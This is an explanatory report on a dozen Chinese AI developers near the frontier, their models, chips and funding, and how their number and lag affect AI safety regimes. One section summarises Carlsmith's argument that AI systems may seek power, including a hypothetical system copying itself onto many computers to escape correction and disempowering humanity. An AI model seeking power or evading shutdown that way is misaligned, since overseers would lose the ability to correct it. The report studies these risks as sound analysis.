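# Chinese AI developers near the frontier: how many there are and how far behind they run

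## Why the number of Chinese developers and their distance from the leaders matter

At the end of 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable general-purpose AI models. About a dozen Chinese companies train models of the same kind, and the best of these models match what the leading American ones could do some months earlier. The Chinese developers include start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and large technology companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent.

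The number of Chinese developers near the frontier and their distance from the leaders matter for safety, though most writing about these developers treats them as one side of a commercial or strategic race. If advanced AI proves dangerous, governments and companies might demand repairs, ban some uses, or hold back stronger models until researchers understand what went wrong. It might be enough for these measures to bind the few companies at the front, or they might have to bind every company able to build such a system. In the second case, it matters a great deal whether there are two more such companies or twelve, and whether they are five years behind or five months.

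### Basic concepts

The *frontier* is the capability of the best AI models that exist at a given date. Companies often finish a model well before they sell it, so the *public frontier*, which counts only released models, is lower. In December 2026 Anthropic published measurements of three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored markedly higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells. OpenAI, the maker of GPT-6.2 Astra, also had an unreleased model in November. Outsiders mostly compare released models, so they miss any stronger models that Chinese or American developers have not released.

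A developer *trains* a model by running a program that adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining teaches the model the patterns in enormous quantities of text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, then teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Both stages run on large numbers of specialised chips, and the total number of arithmetic operations is the model's *training compute*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect.

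Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of a frontier model. The company has an interest in saying so, because it campaigns for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but the engineering choices of its Chinese competitors lend the claim some support. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found that many of them use a "mixture of experts" design, which gets more performance out of limited computing power. The brief links this choice to the chip shortage that American export controls cause.

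A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers often report their own scores, but Meinhardt and colleagues cite a finding by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, that many leading models perform differently when someone else runs the test.

Researchers use benchmarks to estimate a *capability lag*, the number of months by which one developer or country trails another. If a Chinese model released in July matches an American one from the previous November, the lag is eight months. A *near-frontier developer* is a company that trains its own general-purpose models and whose best model trails the public frontier by no more than a stated number of months. The count of such companies therefore depends on that cutoff.

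Many Chinese companies publish *open-weight* models, which anyone may download, run on their own machines and modify. A closed model, such as Claude, runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can repair it or switch it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once other people have copies. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

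A *correction regime* is any set of rules or agreements, such as a law, a treaty or a voluntary promise, meant to make developers find and fix dangerous AI behaviour, or slow down until they can. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a voluntary one. As Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would adopt common limits on the measured strength of its models, and would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

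### The correction premise

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe have to say why people would fail to stop it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out one such argument in unusual detail. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

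1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and execute plans, and that understand what power would do for them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
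4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable because low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

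Carlsmith uses the word "correction" for people noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from succeeding. A laboratory that sees its model trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can easily shut it down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world is much harder to deal with. The *correction premise* is the claim that efforts at correction will come in time and reach far enough. Much of the optimism about AI depends on this premise, and it must be false for arguments for catastrophe to succeed.

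Correction is not a separate premise among Carlsmith's six, but it is part of the reason for doubting two of them. Premise 4 is doubtful partly because Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first and so give warning. Premise 5 is doubtful partly because the world might still contain the problem even after a trillion dollars of damage. If both premises were certain, the product of the six probabilities would be nearly 20%. The hope of correction and Carlsmith's other doubts about these two premises together cut the estimated risk to about a quarter of that.

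Carlsmith thinks a frightening incident could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Countries have held back from technologies before. They have avoided human cloning, and fewer have nuclear weapons than one might have predicted in 1950. But Carlsmith expects more actors to become able to build dangerous systems once the first can. Some will be overconfident or more willing to take risks, and those who spend less on safety may advance faster. Climate change is a sobering comparison, because there have been decades of warnings but too many parties are involved for any one of them to solve the problem.

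A second group of developers some months behind the leaders challenges the correction premise. Suppose the lag is eight months and the American companies stop in January after discovering that their newest systems seek power. If nothing binds the Chinese developers and they keep their pace, their models reach the same level in September. The halt gives the American companies eight months to find a remedy that the Chinese developers will also adopt, either because it is cheap or because someone can compel them. The American companies can foresee this in January, which weakens their reason to stop. The Chinese developers might not keep their pace, though, since followers who learn a lot from the leaders' models would slow down if the leaders did.

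The number of developers matters in itself. If one failure anywhere is enough to cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one can fall quickly as the number of developers grows, even if each is careful. Suppose each developer has an independent 95% chance of catching its dangerous systems in time. The chance that all of them succeed is then about 86% with three developers and about 46% with fifteen. The 95% is invented, and independence is unrealistic because, as Carlsmith points out, safety may turn out to be easy for everyone or hard for everyone. More developers could even help, since defenders would have capable AI of their own and other systems might get in the way of one that seeks power.

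Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a step in the argument that comes before correction, the inference from "power would be useful to many AI systems" to "many AI systems would seize it at humanity's expense". Thorstad observes that money is useful to nearly everyone, but few people rob banks, because they care about other things as well. In support, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused the idea of giving everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do with real opportunities, but the argument still has the gap Thorstad identifies. If Thorstad is right, correction matters less than Carlsmith supposes. It still matters because people can misuse an AI system that does not seek power itself, and whether they can use it for a cyberattack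 or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards.

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories were proposing to slow down, but proposals for a slowdown differ over whom to bind. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI models to improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He also asked Washington to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. His plan would therefore restrain the leaders by agreement and everyone behind them by restricting access to chips and equipment. China's commerce ministry objected, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that China signs too, according to a passage quoted in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. In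 November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews each principle in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and of the equipment for making those chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers, who had to catch up with a technology while losing access to the best hardware for it. Many began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

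DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers. Its ability and low cost startled investors, and the chip designer Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock market history as a result. Specialists had followed DeepSeek for some time, but R1 surprised the wider American public. By December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that were releasing powerful open-weight models.

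Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights on 27 July. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, the building of the visible part of websites and applications. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* took this as the end of a lead that most estimates had put at six to twelve months. A few rankings from the week of a release are weak evidence for that conclusion. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told DW for *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that great test scores might not reflect actual learning. By December the American companies were also selling newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

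The American government tightened its controls on chip sales in November 2026. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers the controls, announced a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting around them by using the same chips remotely, in data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for advanced chips bound for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

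## The start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun

Five of the Chinese companies near the frontier are start-ups whose main business is AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Chinese media used to group the last four with Baichuan and 01.AI as the "six little tigers". Baichuan and 01.AI have since given up building general-purpose models, according to 节点财经's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a Chinese business press article that attributes the group's break-up to the shock of DeepSeek's success.

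Developers usually give both a model's total number of parameters, or weights, and its number of *active* parameters, which are the ones used to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word). In the models below, the active parameters are a small fraction of the total.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund he co-founded that uses AI to trade. DeepSeek's stated aim is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By November 2026 it was also raising outside money. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* put the total so far at 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.6 billion), with the battery maker CATL and Tencent, a technology company that trains competing models, leading the second funding round.

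DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the finished V4-Pro on 13 August, according to its release list. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, and the smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. In their newsletter issue *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought Flash was the better achievement and found Pro disappointing for its size.

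DeepSeek then improved the smaller model, releasing V4.1-Flash on 10 September and an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. The company said that V4.1-Flash beat the newest models from Moonshot and Z.ai on several benchmarks, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). The weights of the October update carry the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026) adds that DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run its models, and cites outside estimates that the company's gross margin on their output is as high as 90%. DeepSeek's low prices therefore need not mean that it sells at a loss.

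DeepSeek trained V3, the main model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 American export limits.

### Moonshot

Yang Zhilin and others founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. Its models are named Kimi, after its chatbot. Alibaba, which also develops its own models, disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, though later funding rounds have probably diluted that stake. In June 2026, 节点财经 reported that Moonshot had just raised $2 billion and was in no hurry to go public. Less than three months later, it had reportedly applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026).

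Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The American testing body CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 from that August. CAISI also saw the model as a sign that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the level of the best domestic models.

Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it was by far the largest open-weight model at that date and almost twice the size of V4-Pro. K3.1 Pro came out fourteen weeks later, on 23 October. Moonshot explained on its Kimi website that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, spread over hundreds of kinds of task at once. The company could therefore improve the model substantially without repeating the pretraining.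 It promised to release the weights by 4 November. Customers who use the model on Moonshot's computers pay $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Moonshot used Nvidia's H800 chips to train K2, the 2025 model on which K2 Thinking is based. 节点财经 describes Moonshot's strategy as the purest of the group because it concentrates on the general-purpose model, while its rivals have specialised in certain customers or devices.

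### Z.ai

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. It released the first of its GLM language models in March 2021, before most of its Chinese competitors existed. On 8 January 2026 it listed its shares in Hong Kong, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and reports that revenue had doubled every year since 2022. Its market value rose from $7 billion on listing to $65 billion by mid-July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. The company plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital.

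Z.ai makes much of its money by installing models on the computers of government bodies and companies. It is on the Entity List, an American register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, had 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June with open weights, then GLM-5.3 in the summer and GLM-5.4 on 23 November. GLM-5.4, the newest, can process images and up to a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai describes GLM-5.2 as a model for long tasks and GLM-5.4 as a step towards "generalized coding".

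GLM-5.4 is also Z.ai's first "looped" model. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, but GLM-5.4 runs a group of layers several times on the same token, with each pass refining the previous result. This adds depth without adding parameters, so the model needs more computation but no more memory for its weights. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, notes that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab had released a looped model three days earlier. Z.ai at first offered GLM-5.4 only to subscribers and said it would release the weights after "necessary safety hardening".

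### MiniMax

Yan Junjie, a former executive of the computer-vision company SenseTime, founded MiniMax in Shanghai in late 2021. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, shortly after Z.ai. 节点财经 put its June market value at nearly HK$150 billion (about US$19 billion), less than a third of Z.ai's. MiniMax has grown mainly by selling to consumers and to customers outside China.

MiniMax launched its newest model, M4, on 3 December 2026. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. According to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), MiniMax plans to release the weights a few weeks after the launch. The company's shares rose by as much as 48% after the launch (Caixin, *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%*, 2026). In its own evaluation from launch week, MiniMax placed M4 at the front of both Chinese and open-weight models on most of the tasks it examined.

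MiniMax is unusually open about its shortage of chips. It subtitled its announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints" and writes that it ran into the limits of several kinds of chip at nearly every stage, from pretraining to daily operation. It designed M4 to run on different makes of chip, including Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary. Caixin describes the work on Chinese chips as *inference*, the running of a finished model, which is easier to move to unfamiliar hardware than training.

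MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip produces three times as much text as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, when each user receives 100 tokens a second. The 950DT has half the GB300's fast memory and 13% of its computing power. But the comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it mainly shows how efficiently M4 runs, not that the 950DT is a better chip than the GB300.

### StepFun

Jiang Daxin, a former vice-president of Microsoft, founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023. Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became StepFun's chairman in January 2026. That month the company raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) from Tencent and others, and in May it was close to raising another $2.5 billion. These details come from 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026), which also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that StepFun was about to apply for a Hong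 Kong listing at a valuation of up to $12 billion.

StepFun wants its models inside devices, and says they run on more than 42 million phones and cars. 节点财经 argues that this makes commercial sense because a carmaker that has built a model into its dashboard can't switch to a cheaper one in an afternoon, as a software developer can. StepFun's revenue in 2025 was about 500 million yuan ($74 million). In August 2026 the company was reportedly reorganising around two businesses, general-purpose models and devices that run AI agents (TechNode, *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses*, 2026).

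At the end of May, StepFun released Step 3.7 Flash, an open-weight model built for speed and low cost rather than maximum capability. Of the five start-ups, StepFun has the weakest claim to being near the frontier, and a strict cutoff would exclude it.

### Mixture of experts

All five companies build mixture-of-experts models. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. In a *dense* model, every weight takes part in the calculation for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer instead contains many small networks side by side, the "experts", and handles a token in three steps:

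1. A small network called the router calculates a score for each expert from the token's numbers.
2. The handful of experts with the highest scores process the token. The others do nothing and cost no arithmetic.
3. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

The router learns its scores during training, along with the rest of the model. Without correction, it tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers add a mechanism that distributes them more evenly. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one that balances text and images separately.

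Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs about 98 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need 3.2 trillion, about 33 times as many. Training takes more operations per token, but the ratio is the same.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
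|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.4% |

The factor of 33 overstates the real advantage, because a dense model of 1.6 trillion parameters would probably be more capable than V4-Pro. The design also doesn't save memory, because the router may select any expert at any moment, so all of them have to stay loaded. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up 1,600 gigabytes, more than eleven of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold.

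V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token of the user's prompt, because most of the prompt passes through only the first part of the network. This helps coding agents, which may process a large body of existing code to change a few lines. Beyond the 552 billion parameters, the model has another 196 billion in a kind of lookup table, which adds stored information with very little extra arithmetic.

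### Cheaper attention

The other part of a model that uses a lot of computing resources is *attention*, which relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the *KV cache*. To produce the next token, it compares the current position with all the stored keys and blends the values according to how well their keys match.

With plain attention, the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons in each layer, so a million tokens take about 500 billion. The cache also grows with the length, and it normally sits in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and mounted next to the processor. MiniMax says a shortage of this memory in China is one of the main limits on its research.

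The two basic remedies, which can be combined, are to compress the cache, so that one entry stands for several tokens, and to search it for the most relevant entries and ignore the rest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the April models, describes a mixture of two kinds of attention. One compresses the cache and selects the most relevant entries, and the other compresses it much more heavily. V4.1-Flash also shares one cache among several layers.

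MiniMax gives figures for its own version. M4 has 68 attention layers, and all of them work in roughly this way:

1. Parallel parts of the attention mechanism share the same keys and values, which makes the cache smaller.
2. The system divides the cache into blocks, and a compact index estimates which blocks matter for the next token.
3. The model applies attention to those blocks only.
4. Most of the cache sits on ordinary solid-state drives. The system predicts which blocks a layer will need and fetches them while the previous layer is still calculating.

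If the index picks one block in a hundred, the model makes about as many comparisons to write the next token after a million tokens of text as plain attention would after ten thousand, plus the work of searching the index. MiniMax reports that M4 needs a quarter as much cache per token as the company's previous design, processes prompts about 4.5 times as fast and writes eight times as fast. These figures do not show how M4 compares with American models, whose makers publish little about their designs.

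Efficient inference also helps make models more capable, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's many attempts at each task. A company that can generate eight times as much text on the same chips can do far more of this training. MiniMax's reinforcement learning for M4 used 20% as much compute as pretraining, and K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 came entirely from further reinforcement learning.

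These techniques help companies short of chips build strong models, but they do not by themselves explain how those companies could catch up, because anyone can read the technical reports. Z.ai adopted a form of DeepSeek's selective attention in GLM-5, and American developers can do the same with more chips.

### A different leader every few months

Since late 2025, no Chinese company has led the others for long. The table lists models that each had a good claim to be the strongest Chinese model at release. Several of these claims rest on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

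| Date | Model | Developer | Grounds for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Strongest Chinese model in tests by CAISI |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Probably the strongest open-weight model of any country, according to CAISI |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Ahead of earlier Chinese flagships on the Intelligence Index, as scaling01 noted |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Ahead of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on several benchmarks, by DeepSeek's account in China Economic Review |
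| By 20 October 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | First among open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, according to Brand and Lambert |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 55 points on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 that day, according to Willison |
| 3 December 2026 | M4 | MiniMax | At the front of Chinese models on most tasks, by MiniMax's own account |

The claims are not equally strong, because CAISI ran its own tests, while the entries for September and December rely on the developers' own statements. In the spring of 2026 there was no clear leader. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi all released new models within a few weeks, and Brand and Lambert judged Xiaomi's to be level with those of Moonshot and Z.ai.

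Even so, Moonshot is the only company to appear more than once, and others were close behind it each time. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that when K3.1 Pro came out, it displaced models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek that were days or weeks old. Without Moonshot, the best open-weight model on the Intelligence Index in late October would still have been Chinese. Losing one company would slow the others somewhat, because they learn from its published work. But a promise by any one company to hold back its next model would probably delay the strongest Chinese model by only weeks or a few months, unless the rest made the same promise.

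## The large companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the newcomers

The start-ups train their models largely with investors' money. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent fund theirs with revenue from shopping, video and games, while newer entrants such as Xiaomi and Meituan use revenue from phones and food delivery. These companies can lose money on AI for years, and a weak model would not ruin them. Alibaba and Tencent also profit when some of the start-ups do well, because Alibaba owns part of Moonshot and Tencent has invested in DeepSeek and StepFun.

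### Alibaba

Alibaba runs some of China's biggest shopping sites and a large cloud computing business. It releases its Qwen models in many sizes, for text, images and sound. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this variety to Alibaba's resources, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each have to concentrate on one flagship model.

Other developers often adapt the smaller Qwen models, usually by training them further for a particular task or language. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, more than from any other family. This count measures adoption, so it is weak evidence of how capable Alibaba's best model is. The wide adoption also means that a dangerous flaw in an open Qwen model could persist in thousands of models derived from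 it.

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 and called it second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. It had published no benchmark results or weights to support the claim (Constantin, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*, 2026). Qwen3.8-Max followed on 3 August, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and accepts up to a million tokens of input (Xinhua, *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

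In Alibaba's own tests, its largest model performed roughly on par with Fable 5. On Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers, it became the highest-ranked Chinese model for text but remained below several Anthropic models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). It ranked second in the world on tasks involving images.

The newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November with the same number of parameters. Alibaba said it beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding, but *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's own charts were less favourable. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 (59.6) and Kimi K3.1 (67.2). Cost improved more clearly, with the average task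 on Alibaba's internal test of office work falling to $1.67 from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max.

Alibaba also designs chips. In September its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. In the July to September quarter of 2026, the company's capital spending, largely on data centres and chips, rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), and its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% to nearly 61 billion yuan (ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026)).

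### ByteDance

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Its research division, Seed, develops the models behind Doubao, a chatbot app that reportedly passed 100 million daily users in December 2025 (DoNews' *字节Seed*). DoNews' *字节调整AI战略* (2026) gives a figure of more than 200 million for the first half of 2026, but a language model wrote that news item, so the figure needs confirmation from a better source.

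ByteDance publishes unusually little about its best language models for a company with so many users. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, insists on developing them entirely in-house and keeping them proprietary, according to DoNews. The company has released the weights of some other models, including Seed-OSS in 2025. Outside China, its video generator, Seedance, is better known than its language models.

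On 3 December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a manager at ByteDance's Seed division, said in a talk that the company was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) describes the talk as the first systematic account of the division's technical thinking by anyone in its management. Companies rarely volunteer that they are behind, so Zhu's statement deserves more weight than a claim of parity at a product launch.

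The gap is partly a choice. ByteDance has decided against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, although Zhu called it the easiest way to release a capable model within months. The talk gave two reasons:

- Future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read, which would leave less for others to copy.
- Trillions of tokens of distilled data would improve a model quickly but hide whether the company's own pretraining had been any good.

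If ByteDance keeps to this policy, a halt by the leading American developers would slow it less than it would slow a company that learns from their models.

Seed's published research has also helped its competitors. In October 2025 Seed released Ouro, a small looped model, thirteen months before Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is also looped. DeepSeek built on another Seed idea, Hyper-Connections, which gives information several parallel paths through a network. ByteDance's next model will reportedly be much larger than its current ones. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported a planned size of 5 trillion parameters, nearly twice that of Kimi K3.

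ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange, so its finances mostly reach the public through leaks. Feng (2026) reported in May that the company had raised its planned capital spending for the year and was giving Chinese chips a larger share of it (*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). Bloomberg reported the same month that managers were considering $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027, four times the 2025 level. These higher figures were under discussion and may never be adopted. Net profit fell slightly in the first half of 2026, to $20 billion, as spending on AI grew (The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*).

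### Tencent

Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app that most people in China use, and a large games business. Its models were called Hunyuan, a name now shortened to Hy. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026) reports that Hunyuan 3.0 came out in April 2026. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, leads Tencent's AI development. According to DoNews, more than 70 people left ByteDance's Seed team in the year to April 2026, and 30 of them joined Tencent to work on its AI infrastructure.

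A preview of Hy4 followed on 28 August with open weights and 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Tencent (2026). It could be slow on complicated questions and sometimes checked its own work too much. The finished Hy4, launched on 4 November, can also interpret images. Tencent ranks it among the world's leading open models, a more modest claim than Alibaba's. It released the weights on 20 November (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026).

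Tencent's spending has grown faster than its reputation as a model developer. Its capital spending from July to September 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than six times as much as a year earlier. It totaled 166 billion yuan (about $25 billion) over the first nine months, according to 李's *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (2026). In *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026), 智东西 calculated from the accounts that new AI products reduced the quarter's operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan.

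One of these products, the work assistant WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users in early November. Those users consumed over 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million each. Nobody reads or types that much, so agents must account for most of it. Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat, had 30 million daily users, and Tencent wants to offer it to all 1.4 billion people on WeChat.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the shortage of advanced chips to delay the company's next model. According to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026), he thinks Chinese chips are already good enough to run Tencent's finished models.

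### Baidu and Huawei

Baidu, the search company, was once the best-known Chinese advocate of closed models. It changed course in June 2025 by releasing the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that its best model was statistically tied for first place on Chatbot Arena that December with the leading American models and those of three other Chinese companies. Baidu can train a competitive model, but a tie in users' votes is weak evidence of how well the model handles difficult work.

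Huawei has its own model family, Pangu, but affects the frontier more through its chips. MiniMax designed M4 to run on them, and on 26 November 2026 DeepSeek adapted part of its open attention software for Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*. A rule that bound Huawei only as a model developer would therefore miss most of its influence.

### What steady income buys

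| Company | Income | Capital spending | Strongest language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Revenue of $41 billion, July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion, July to September 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 16 November 2026, closed |
| ByteDance | Net profit of $20 billion, January to June 2026 | $70 billion under discussion for 2026 | Seed models used in Doubao, closed |
| Tencent | Revenue of about $31 billion, July to September 2026 | About $12 billion, July to September 2026 | Hy4, 4 November 2026, open weights |

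DeepSeek had raised about $15.6 billion in outside money by November, which would have covered less than four months of Tencent's capital spending.

Despite all their money, the large companies are not well ahead of the start-ups, which have produced most of the models with a good claim to be China's best since late 2025. One reason is that the large companies' data centres also serve hundreds of millions of users and many cloud customers, which leaves less computing power for training. Another is that American rules limit which chips they can buy, however much they can pay.

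Money may matter more as developers run out of human writing to train on. Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading American laboratories pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. At least half of the American laboratories' tokens were generated by models, according to the same estimates. Most generated text isn't good enough to keep, so Zhu estimated that a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones. Companies with large data centres can do this more easily than start-ups.

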